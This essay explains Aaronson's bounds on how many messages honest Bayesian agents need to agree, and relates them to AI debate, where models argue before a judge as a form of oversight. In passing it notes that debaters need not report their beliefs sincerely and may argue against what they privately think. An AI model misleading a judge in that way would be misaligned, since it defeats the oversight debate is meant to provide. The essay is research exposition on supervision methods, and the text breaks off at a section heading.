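# Aaronson's agreement protocol and how many messages an AI debate needs

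## Agreement between Bayesian agents, AI debate, and three ways to count cost

An agreement protocol is a procedure in which two or more agents with different evidence exchange messages until their estimates of some quantity match. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems, in which two models argue over a question and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. The theory of agreement developed in economics from the 1970s, and debate was proposed in AI safety research in 2018. Both need the conversation to be far shorter than a full statement of what the speakers know. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004) proved that short conversations are enough for agreement, because the number of messages two honest agents need depends on how closely they want to agree and not on how much they know. What this implies for debate depends on how similar the two settings are.

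### States, priors and estimates

A *state of the world* is one complete description of how things might be, and the theory assumes there are finitely many. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each state, and these probabilities are its *prior*. When evidence arrives, the agent removes the states that the evidence excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Agents have a *common prior* if they start from the same probabilities, so any later difference of opinion comes from a difference in what they have seen. Critics of the theory mostly object to the assumption of a common prior.

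*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) gives an example in which a stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. One agent learns the stranger's sex and another learns the stranger's age. Each agent's evidence divides the four possible states into groups of states that the agent cannot tell apart, and this division is the agent's *knowledge partition*. The first agent's groups are the two men and the two women, and the second agent's are the two old people and the two young people. If the stranger is an old woman, the first agent puts the probability of "woman" at 100% and the second puts it at 50%.

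The agents care about some quantity f, which has a value between 0 and 1 in each state. It could be the probability of a future event, or 1 where a claim is true and 0 where it is false. An agent's *estimate* is the average of f over the states the agent still considers possible, weighted by the prior. Messages change estimates by splitting groups of states. When Alice announces a number, Bob rules out every state in which she would have announced a different one. He can do this only if he knows what evidence Alice would have had in each state, which is a strong assumption. It holds by definition in Aaronson's model, because the description of a state includes what each agent has learned.

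Exact agreement is often more than anyone needs, so Aaronson works with two tolerances. Write a and b for Alice's and Bob's estimates after some number of messages. The agents have reached *(ε, δ)-agreement* when

Pr[ |a − b| > ε ] ≤ δ,

that is, when their estimates lie within ε of each other except with probability at most δ. The probability here is the one that the common prior assigns. If the real world favours states that both agents thought vanishingly unlikely, the guarantee is worth little.

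### A conversation that needs two messages

Aaronson gives a small example in which one message is not enough. Let x and y be independent fair bits, so the four possible states each have prior probability 1/4. Alice sees x, Bob sees y, and both want to estimate (2x + y)/3. Alice averages over y, so her estimate is 1/6 if x = 0 and 5/6 if x = 1. Bob averages over x, so his estimate is 1/3 if y = 0 and 2/3 if y = 1.

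Suppose both bits are 1. Alice announces 5/6. She would have said 1/6 had x been 0, so Bob now knows that x = 1, and since he can already see y he knows the answer, which is 1. Alice is still at 5/6, because her own announcement taught her nothing about y. Bob replies with 1, and only then does she know it too. The other three states work the same way:

| x, y | True value | Alice at the start | Bob at the start | Bob after Alice speaks | Alice after Bob replies |
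|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

Before any messages, the agents' estimates differ by 1/6 in two of the states and by 1/2 in the other two, so the agents already have (1/6, 1/2)-agreement. After Alice's message, the estimates differ by 1/6 in every state, which is (1/6, 0)-agreement. A smaller ε also requires Bob's reply. Bob's message alone is not enough either, because if he announces his estimate and Alice sends nothing, she knows the answer but he is off by 1/3.

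The example is unusually easy in one respect, because each estimate reveals all the evidence behind it. Estimates normally reveal much less. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) imagines a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who has seen a single head. A listener who hears "2/3" cannot tell which evidence the speaker has seen, or how much weight the estimate deserves.

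### Common knowledge and the end of disagreement

Aumann's theorem concerns what agents can go on believing once their opinions are *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge.

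In terms of partitions, a fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout a set built from the true state. The set first gains every state that Alice cannot tell apart from the true one, then every state that Bob cannot tell apart from any of those, and so on, alternating between them until it stops growing. Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates are equal. To see why, note that the final set consists of whole groups from Alice's partition. Her estimate is the same in all of them, so it equals the average over the entire set. The set also consists of whole groups from Bob's partition, so his estimate equals the same average.

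Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as Aumann shows with an example that has four equally likely states. Alice cannot tell state 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Bob can recognise state 4 but cannot tell 1, 2 and 3 apart. The event in question happens in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. Alice's estimate is 1/2, Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. They still disagree because Bob can't be sure that Alice knows his estimate. He thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 she would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

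When they start talking, Bob says "1/3", which publicly rules out state 4. If the state were 3, Alice would now be certain that the event does not happen, and would say "0". Instead she says "1/2" again. Although her number has not changed, Bob learns from it that the state is not 3 and moves to 1/2 himself.

In this back-and-forth, called the *standard protocol*, the agents take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what it hears. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that the protocol always ends in agreement if the agents have finite partitions and a common prior. If Alice's announcement would split none of Bob's groups, Bob already knows her estimate in every state. If Bob's announcement would also split none of Alice's groups, both estimates are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem. Until then, the announcements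 keep splitting someone's partition, which can happen only finitely many times because there are finitely many states.

Neither theorem gives a useful bound on the length of the conversation. Aumann's theorem describes where the conversation must end, but not how long the agents take to get there. The counting argument caps the number of announcements, but the cap grows with the number of states, and n bits of knowledge make 2ⁿ states. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that long conversations occur. For any whole number k, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting opinions for k − 1 steps and then agree at step k. Four decades later, *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) showed that any finite list of alternating opinions can be the opening of a perfectly rational conversation, given some common prior and pair of partitions, as long as whenever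 one speaker claims complete certainty, the other agrees at once. For example, two agents can say 1/4 four times between them and then both jump to 3/4. So an onlooker who sees only the announced numbers cannot tell from them whether the speakers are reasoning well or how close they are to the end.

In the blog post *How Long Until We Get Along?*, Aaronson (2004) remarked that nobody in the large economics and philosophy literature seemed to have asked how many rounds agreement takes. Aaronson suspected that the number would be large, and that honest friends might go on disagreeing because they do not have their entire lives to talk. The suspicion was wrong, since about 1/(δε²) messages always suffice.

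### Debate as a contest before a judge

People can reward a model for good answers only if they can tell which answers are good, and for hard enough tasks they cannot. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes to address this by training models to debate. Two models receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and the models learn by playing against copies of themselves, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, a developer can skip the debate and use the answer directly.

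Debate relies on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. "AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at each step, and the debate stops when one side sees that nothing more it could say would change the verdict. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters choose their moves well, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by counting the score of one game between them.

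Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. With a judge that can run only quick (polynomial-time) checks, debate with ideal play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory and no limit on time. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

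### Two different kinds of conversation

The agents in an agreement protocol report their estimates sincerely and succeed when the two estimates match, without needing a judge. Debaters try to win. They can privately agree throughout and still argue opposite sides, and neither has to change its mind because only the judge's opinion decides the outcome. The two-bit example relied on sincere reports. Bob could infer x from Alice's 5/6 because she would have said 1/6 if x had been different. If Alice gained from a high verdict, she would say 5/6 whatever x was, so Bob would learn nothing about x from her message.

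Another difference is in what the speakers have that their listener lacks. This is less obvious, but I think it is just as important for what follows.

Aaronson's agents reason equally well but have different evidence. Irving and colleagues' debaters both see the question and differ from the judge mainly in ability. When a question is too large to show the judge, the debaters may reveal parts of it, but only parts that they cannot fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Alice and Bob do something very similar in the two-bit example, where each reports a number that depends on a coin the other never sees, but this works only because they are honest.

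The two theories also define success differently. A debate is meant to produce a correct verdict, while Aaronson asks only how long the agents take to agree and considers it irrelevant whether their estimates match external reality. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had already noted in 1982 that the agreed estimate can differ from the one the agents would have reached by pooling their evidence.

### Messages, reading and computation

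A "short" conversation can mean one with few messages, little for the judge to read, or little work for the participants. These measures differ in an example from Irving and colleagues, where Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime.

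For n = 100, the debate takes about 100 rounds, and the judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test one number. But to play honestly, Alice has to know the true counts, and the counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which here is about a million billion.

Aaronson's 1/(δε²) bound limits the number of *messages exchanged*. This differs from the number of bits sent, because an estimate is a real number and could run to many digits. Aaronson counts the length of messages separately. Each agent in an agreement protocol takes in every message it receives, so a long conversation also gives each agent many messages to process.

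The number of *bits the judge reads* can be far smaller than the number the debaters write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the input and the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict. This definition does not limit the length of the transcript. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser unit. It treats human judgement as a black box that answers yes or no, and counts the questions put to it. A question might take a person a second or a week to answer, so question counts and bit counts are not interchangeable.

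The early theorems do not count *computation*. Aumann's agents average over every possible state, which Aaronson points out is clearly impractical for agents with 10,000 bits of knowledge. The 2018 debate proposal does not limit computation enough either. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), it assumes that an honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Their paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Limits on computation also matter for training. In its sketch of a safety case built on debate, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, requires that honesty be the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power, because training cannot reach an equilibrium that only debaters with unlimited computing power could play.

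## Aaronson's protocol for agents with unlimited computation

In his main theorem on the length of conversations, Aaronson proves that Alice and Bob reach (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages of the standard protocol, for any f and any shared prior. As before, the agents are honest and know each other's knowledge partitions. They can also calculate any estimate exactly, however much computation that takes, though Aaronson relaxes this last assumption later in the paper.

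Aaronson gives the example of two people discussing the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. He thinks the world would be remarkably different if an hour's conversation could bring any two people's estimates within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4. Ideal agents need at most 64 messages for this, or about one a minute. To agree within 0.1 with probability at least 0.9 (ε = δ = 0.1), they need at most 1,000.

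### Why every message makes progress

The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all states, weighted by the common prior. This average measures how far evidence has spread the estimates out. For example, let f be 1 if a fair coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. Someone who has not seen the coin always estimates 1/2, so their average square is 1/4. Someone who has seen it estimates 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so their average square is 1/2. Both people's estimates average 1/2, so the difference in average square comes only from the spread.

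Let e₀ be Alice's opening announcement, e₁ Bob's reply, e₂ Alice's next announcement, and so on. S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the averages of e₀², e₁² and e₂².

Suppose Alice has just announced the number a. The average of f over all the states in which she would have announced a is also a, because this set consists of groups from her partition that each average to a. Bob now knows that the true state is in this set. His evidence divides the set into smaller groups, and his new estimate is the average of f over the group that contains the true state. That estimate varies from group to group, but its average over the whole set is still a, because dividing a set into groups does not change its overall average.

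When numbers average to a, the average of their squares is a² plus their average squared distance from a. So within this set the average square goes up, from a² for Alice's announcement to a² plus the average of (Bob's estimate − a)². Averaging over everything Alice might have announced gives

S₍t+1₎ = S₍t₎ + average of (e₍t+1₎ − e₍t₎)².

Alice learns nothing from her own announcement, so afterwards she still holds e₍t₎, while Bob holds e₍t+1₎. The last term is therefore the average squared difference between their estimates. If they have not reached (ε, δ)-agreement, their estimates differ by more than ε with probability more than δ, so the average squared difference is more than δε². Each message that does not bring them to agreement therefore adds more than δε² to S. Since estimates lie between 0 and 1, S does too, so there are fewer than 1/(δε²) such messages.

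We can check this with the two-bit example, where Alice sees x, Bob sees y and both estimate (2x + y)/3. Alice opens with 1/6 or 5/6, and the average square is 13/36. Bob replies with 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the average square is 14/36. The average square rises by 1/36, which is the square of 1/6, the gap between their estimates in every state after Alice speaks.

### A random walk between 0 and 1

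Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. Aaronson points out that if they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect him to move to 90%, whereas in an ordinary argument she might hope to pull him up to 10% or 15%. His new estimate might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but from her point of view it averages 90%. Aaronson credits this fact to the economist Robin Hanson. It implies that Alice can never predict in which direction Bob will next disagree with her.

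The announcements therefore form a random walk whose average next step is zero, whatever has happened so far. As long as the agents disagree by about ε, the steps are about ε in size. The walk cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, and it stops if it reaches either end, because an agent who is certain stops updating. *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2004), the text of a talk given a few months before the paper, explains the random walk before giving the algebra. A walk that starts at 1/2 and moves by 0.1 each time takes 25 steps on average to reach an end. Halving the step size makes this four times longer because a random walk keeps doubling back, which is why the bound contains ε² and not ε.

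The bound on the number of messages does not depend on the amount of evidence. Estimates must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far they can spread, however much evidence there is. Alice may know ten thousand relevant facts, but they cannot all shift the estimate by 0.1, and facts that would not change Bob's estimate never need to come up. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) restates the result as independent of the size or complexity of the prior.

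It also helps that agreeing is easier than finding the value of f. If f were a random function of two n-bit strings, one held by each agent, the agents would need to exchange on the order of n bits to get within 1/10 of its value with high probability. Before working on the proof, Aaronson had asked whether near-agreement might also take almost n bits in some cases. Exact agreement can take 2n bits, because in the worst case both agents have to send everything they know.

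The tolerance δ also matters because, when it is above zero, the agents can fail to agree in a few difficult states. Aaronson conjectures that for some f and some prior, agents who must be within ε of each other in every state need to exchange on the order of n bits. The theorem guarantees that both agents enter the conversation expecting to agree, and Aaronson notes that this is very unlike real adversaries.

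### How often the estimates can jump, and what happens to their accuracy

Aaronson uses only the fact that S cannot exceed 1. The same equation has stronger consequences that are not in the paper but take only a few lines to derive.

Let μ be the average of f under the prior, which is what someone with no evidence would estimate. S₀ is at least μ², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. S never exceeds the average of f², because replacing f with its average over a group of states can't increase the average square. Since f is between 0 and 1, f² is at most f, so S never exceeds μ. S can therefore rise by at most μ − μ² over the whole conversation, which is largest when μ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. This reduces Aaronson's bound by a factor of four, to 1/(4δε²), or 16 messages for ε = δ = 1/4 and 250 for ε = δ = 0.1.

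The limit of 1/4 also applies to the sum of all the squared changes from one announcement to the next, averaged over states. Each change larger than ε adds more than ε² to that sum, so on average there are fewer than 1/(4ε²) such changes, however long the agents talk. For ε = 0.1 that is fewer than 25, the same number as in the random walk above. The limit is lower when the prior is lopsided. If f is the truth of a claim with a prior probability of 1%, the sum is limited to μ − μ² = 0.0099 instead of 1/4, so on average there is less than one change larger than 0.1 in the entire conversation.

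Each jump also makes the estimates more accurate on average. The reasoning that relates Bob's estimate to Alice's also relates f to either estimate, so the expected squared error of an announcement is the average of f² minus S. When a message increases S, the expected squared error falls by the same amount. In the two-bit example, Alice's opening announcement is off by 1/6 in every state, so its expected squared error is 1/36, and Bob's reply is exactly right.

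This is an average over the prior, and in some states a perfectly rational exchange moves both agents away from the truth. The error can also stop falling while still large, because agents can agree on a poor estimate.

### Sending two bits instead of a number

Aaronson shows that the protocol is still short when every message is one of three words. Its shortness therefore doesn't depend on Alice encoding all her evidence in the digits of a long estimate.

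This version uses an outside observer, whom Aaronson calls Charlie. Charlie has the same prior as Alice and Bob and hears every message, but has no private evidence. Because Charlie knows nothing that they don't, Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's current estimate. On her turn, Alice compares her estimate with Charlie's and sends a two-bit message: "high" if hers is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same on his turn.

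In the two-bit example, Charlie's estimate starts at 1/2. If x and y are both 1 and ε = 0.1, Alice sends the message "high" rather than a number. Charlie infers that x = 1 and raises the estimate to 5/6. Bob now knows that the answer is 1, so he also sends "high", and Charlie raises the estimate to 1.

In the February talk, Aaronson had used a single bit, meaning "at or above" or "below" Charlie's estimate. The "medium" option helps when large disagreements are rare. Suppose Alice's estimate is almost the same as Charlie's 98% of the time, 0.2 higher 1% of the time and 0.2 lower 1% of the time. With one bit, she would send "above" about half the time, nearly always over a trivial difference, so Charlie would move by only about 0.004. With three options, she would send "high" only when her estimate is 0.2 higher, so Charlie would move by 0.2.

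Aaronson bounds the number of messages by showing that, until the agents agree, each of Alice's turns raises the average squared estimate of Alice, Bob or Charlie by at least δε²/512. Each of these three averages can rise by at most 1, and Bob sends as many messages as Alice, so the agents agree within 3072/(δε²) messages. Aaronson did not try to optimise the constant, and tracking only Charlie's average gives a much smaller one.

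Suppose Alice has just sent a message. The distance between her estimate and Bob's is at most the sum of three distances: from Alice's estimate to Charlie's estimate before the message, from there to Charlie's new estimate, and from there to Bob's estimate. If Alice and Bob have not reached (ε, δ)-agreement, at least one of these distances is more than ε/3 with probability more than δ/3. When the first distance is that large, Alice's message was "high" or "low" and moved Charlie's estimate by more than ε/4. When the second is, the message moved Charlie's estimate by more than ε/3. When the third is, Bob's next message will be "high" or "low" and will move Charlie's estimate by more than ε/4. In every case, the average square of Charlie's estimate rises by more than δε²/48 over the two messages. It can rise by at most 1/4 in total, so Alice and Bob reach agreement within 24/(δε²) messages.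 By then, Charlie's estimate is also within ε of both agents' estimates, with the same probability.

| ε and δ | Standard protocol, Aaronson's bound | Standard protocol, with the rise limited to 1/4 | 2-bit version, Aaronson's bound | 2-bit version, following Charlie alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 16 | 196,608 | 1,536 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 250 | 3,072,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 24,576,000 | 192,000 |

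These are worst-case limits, but they show when the 2-bit version is certain to reduce communication. At ε = δ = 0.1, 24,000 two-bit messages total 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. Agents with less evidence than that between them might as well exchange all of it.

### The observer as a judge

Aaronson introduced Charlie to shorten messages, but Charlie's position is very close to that of a judge in a debate. In the standard protocol, Charlie's estimate equals the speaker's after each announcement. Aaronson's talk already uses this fact, though it calls the observer Eve.

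After Alice announces a, Charlie's estimate is also a, for the same reason that Bob's estimates average to a. Charlie still considers possible every state that fits the conversation so far and in which Alice would have announced a. Those states form whole groups from Alice's partition, and each group averages to a. A judge like Charlie doesn't need to send messages or ask questions. Once the agents agree within ε, the judge is within ε of both. The judge's estimate is also fairly stable. With ε = 0.1, it should make, on average, fewer than 25 jumps larger than 0.1 after the opening announcement.

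The judge should adopt the speaker's estimate only if the two have the same prior and the judge knows that the speaker is honest and calculates correctly. The speaker must also have heard everything the judge has heard, and the judge must have no private evidence. If the judge in the two-bit example had secretly seen that y = 1, then on hearing "5/6" the judge would know that the answer was 1 and would be wrong to settle on 5/6.

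The judge only needs to copy down the last number, without reading the rest of the transcript, knowing the speakers' evidence, or calculating anything. In the 2-bit version, the judge can't interpret "high" without Charlie's current estimate, which depends on every earlier message, on the prior, and on what each agent would have known in each state. The judge therefore has to read more and calculate much more, even though the messages are shorter. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) compares protocols of this kind to financial markets, in which each trader reveals part of an estimate by trading. Like a judge who copies down the last number, someone who watches a share's price gets a summary without having to know why anybody bought or sold.

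A judge who does have evidence is a third agent, and Aaronson extends the bound to any number of agents. Suppose there are N agents and each can send messages only to certain neighbours, in a network where information can get from any agent to any other. Let d be the network's diameter, the largest number of links a message has to cross between two agents. Then on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to reach (ε, δ)-agreement. The agents repeatedly pass their estimates outward from one agent to everyone else, then back to that agent.

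The bound grows with d² because disagreement can build up gradually along a chain. If the agents at two ends of the network differ by ε, neighbours along the chain may differ by only about ε/(2d), and a message between neighbours makes progress in proportion to the square of their difference. Ten agents who all talk through a central member have a diameter of 2, while ten in a line have a diameter of 9, so the line's bound is about 20 times larger. Three agents who can all hear one another have a diameter of 1, and adding a judge with private evidence changes the bound only by a constant factor.

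The guarantee covers each pair of agents separately. For the whole group to agree simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, each pair must reach the stricter (ε, δ/N²)-agreement.

### Agreement that does not last

Aaronson's theorem guarantees that the agents will agree at some step within the limit, but not that they will still agree at the next step. Aaronson notes that for some perverse choices of f and the prior, the agents nearly agree for a long time and then disagree violently. Deciding to stop can also end the agreement. In the talk, Aaronson imagines Alice saying that they now agree and can finish. Bob replies that her wish to finish is itself evidence, and that because of it he no longer agrees with her.

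In the solution given in the talk, the agents pick a random number between 1 and 1/(δε²) before the conversation starts, and stop after that many messages, whatever their estimates are. At most a fraction δ of the possible stopping points leave their estimates more than ε apart, so the agents are unlikely to stop at one. With the tighter limit of 1/4 on the total rise, they can pick from a range a quarter as long. For ε = δ = 0.1, if they stop at a random point in the first 250 messages, their estimates will be within 0.1 of each other with probability at least 90%.

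Agents can take far longer to reach lasting agreement than to agree for the first time. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show this with a guessing game in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. Alice and Bob each receive a number from 1 to k. The numbers are either equal or one apart, and the agents want to know which. Suppose each equal pair is one and a half times as likely as each unequal pair. An agent whose number is 1 or k has only one possible unequal pair to consider, so it puts the chance of a match at 60%. An agent with any other number has two, so it puts the chance at 43%.

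In each round, both agents announce their best guess at the same time. Unless one of them is at an end of the range, both say "unequal", so they agree from the start. They learn only that neither number is 1 or k, which shrinks the range by one at each end. This repeats until one of their numbers is at an end of the remaining range, which takes about 250 rounds on average for k = 1,000. Then an agent says "equal" for the first time, and the agreement may break. Announcing estimates instead would not help, because every agent away from the ends has the same estimate, 43%.

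The agents could have settled the matter at once by each saying whether their number was odd or even, since numbers at most one apart are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even. That takes one bit each, and even stating the whole number takes only ten. The limit on the number of large jumps still holds in this game, but it does not limit the wait between them. A judge who stopped listening after fifty identical announcements would miss the informative one.

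Agreement is more durable with some kinds of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a condition called rectangle substitutes, which means roughly that each agent's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. Under this condition, agents who agree to within ε stay within 10ε^(1/3) of agreement for the rest of the conversation, where both figures are average squared gaps. This bound is useful only when ε is below 0.001, because otherwise 10ε^(1/3) is at least 1.

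### Whether a faster protocol exists

Aaronson uses an example to show that some communication is unavoidable. Each agent receives a random whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ, and both estimate the sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under any protocol, each agent must send the other at least log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits to convey roughly where its own number lies. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, that is 8 bits each. At the same tolerances, the theorem for the standard protocol allows up to ten million messages, far more than this minimum.

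Part of the gap is real, at least for the standard protocol. Aaronson remarks that for ordinary functions, on the order of log(1/ε) steps are usually enough, and that the slow cases need a custom-built f. The one in the paper gives Alice a list of random signs x₁, x₂, … and Bob a list y₁, y₂, …, each sign being +1 or −1. They estimate

F = 1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + y₂x₃ + …),

with any value below 0 or above 1 moved back to the nearest end. At the start only Alice knows x₁, so the agents are 2ε apart. Her announcement reveals x₁ to Bob, which would close the gap, except that Bob can now work out x₁y₁ and moves 2ε away from her again. His reply reveals y₁, and that lets Alice work out y₁x₂. Each message settles one disagreement and opens another of the same size. For δ = 1/2, this goes on for at least on the order of (1/ε²)/log(1/ε) messages, almost as long as the upper bound permits.

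Aaronson's paper also presents an *attenuated protocol*, which is meant to settle this example in two short messages. Alice sends her first few signs with deliberate noise, so that each sign is less reliable than the one before and the last is pure chance. Bob does the same. The increasing noise is meant to replace the one full-sized disagreement that an abrupt stop would leave with many small ones, which count for little when squared. According to the paper, about 11 signs in each direction are enough for δ = 1/2, no matter how small ε is.

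However, the proof has a gap. Aaronson writes Bob's final estimate as if Bob had a weakened copy of each true sign. But Bob has only the signs he received, and when noise has flipped one, it moves his estimate in the wrong direction. With these errors included, the root-mean-square difference between the final estimates is about 4.9ε with 11 signs, compared with 2ε before anyone spoke. No other schedule of independent noise brings it below 2ε. A companion theorem, which uses a single f for every ε and two messages of order 1/ε bits, has almost the same proof and so has the same problem.

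Two messages are still enough if they can be long. Alice can send her entire list of signs, and Bob can reply with the exact value of F. These two messages replace a very long exchange, but Alice's is as long as her list. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of how much the agents have to tell each other.

Aaronson left open whether any f forces agents to exchange on the order of 1/ε or 1/ε² bits under every protocol, and the question still appears to be open. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents who must agree on M quantities, and proves that some cases require on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. For two agents and one quantity, this is again log(1/ε). Progress on the upper bound depends on extra assumptions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows that on the order of log(1/ε) bits are enough under rectangle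 substitutes, which matches Aaronson's lower bound. For evidence in general, nobody seems to know whether the best protocol for ε = 0.001 needs a few dozen bits or a few million.

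## Aaronson's simulation for agents with limited computation

Even if agents can agree after a short conversation, working out what to say could take them billions of years. With 10,000 bits of relevant detail, an agent in the standard protocol may have to average over 2^10,000 states and, after each message, work out what the other agent would have said in each one. Aaronson's second main result is a version of the protocol that agents can imitate by random sampling. The computation this takes doesn't depend on the amount of evidence, but it is still far too much for any real computer.

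### Bayesian wannabes

In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Hanson studied agents who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. According to the blog post *A Model Disagreement*, such agents know they make mistakes and try to adjust for them. If two wannabes agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree about an average error that does not depend on the state of the world. For example, if they go on disagreeing about future sea levels, they must also disagree about how far off their estimates tend to be, which no fact about the sea could settle. Hanson announced an early draft, titled "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information", in the mailing-list message *Re: Opinions as Evidence* (1997).

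Hanson's theorem does not give wannabes a way to reach agreement. It is also unclear what should count as success, because bounded agents can agree for bad reasons. Aaronson points out that if two agents ignore all their evidence and always answer 1/3, they agree before either speaks. If one of them always answered 2/3 instead, with equal justification, they would never agree, however long they talked. Agreement is interesting only if both agents try in good faith to reason as Bayesians.

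Aaronson's test of good faith uses an imaginary referee with unlimited computing power. The referee sees the true state ω and the transcript M, and tries to tell whether the speakers were ideal Bayesians or wannabes imitating them. The wannabes pass if every yes-or-no test Φ that the referee might apply satisfies

| Pr[Φ(ω, M) = yes, ideal agents] − Pr[Φ(ω, M) = yes, wannabes] | ≤ ζ,

where the common prior supplies the probabilities of the states and ζ can be as small as one likes, say 0.00001. If the two kinds of speaker are equally likely, a referee who sees one transcript can identify the right kind with probability at most 1/2 + ζ/2.

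An unbounded Alice who talks to a bounded Bob cannot tell that he is bounded either, since the referee knows at least as much about him as she does. Even if she knew he was bounded, she would send almost the same messages. The test also covers accuracy, because the referee knows the true state. Wannabes who pass therefore make the same errors as ideal agents about equally often. For example, if an ideal agent's last message is within 0.1 of the true value 90% of the time, a wannabe's must be within 0.1 of it 90% of the time, give or take ζ.

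Aaronson presents the test as sufficient but not necessary for an honest agreement, and compares it to Turing's argument that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking. Nayebi calls the test a "Bayesian Turing Test".

### Two abilities

Aaronson assumes that the agents can calculate f in any given state and can sample from either agent's initial beliefs, given any evidence that agent might have. For example, Alice can sample evidence that Bob might hold, with the probabilities that her own evidence implies. She can also suppose that Bob holds some particular evidence y, and sample evidence that he would then think she might hold. Aaronson treats both abilities as black boxes and measures the computation the simulation needs by the number of times an agent uses them.

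An agent may calculate f with a small error and sample from a slightly wrong distribution, as long as it can make the error η arbitrarily small in time polynomial in 1/η.

The second ability is the more demanding one. Aaronson calls it debatable that Alice should have "someone else's" sampling subroutine, but defends the assumption because the agents already know each other's knowledge partitions. If Alice knows which states Bob would consider possible, there is no particular reason she should be worse than Bob at sampling from them. People do something similar when they imagine a situation and ask what someone else would think of it.

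This defence explains why Alice can sample as well as Bob can, but it doesn't explain how either of them can sample at all. Suppose Alice's evidence is a pair of large random primes and Bob's evidence is their product. Anyone can draw a state from the prior by choosing two primes and multiplying them. But to sample from Bob's beliefs, an agent must recover the primes from the product, and no published method does this quickly on an ordinary computer. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* describes Aaronson's result as a reduction from the problem of taking part in an agreement protocol to the problem of computing and sampling from correct posteriors, which may itself be hard.

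### Why the messages need noise

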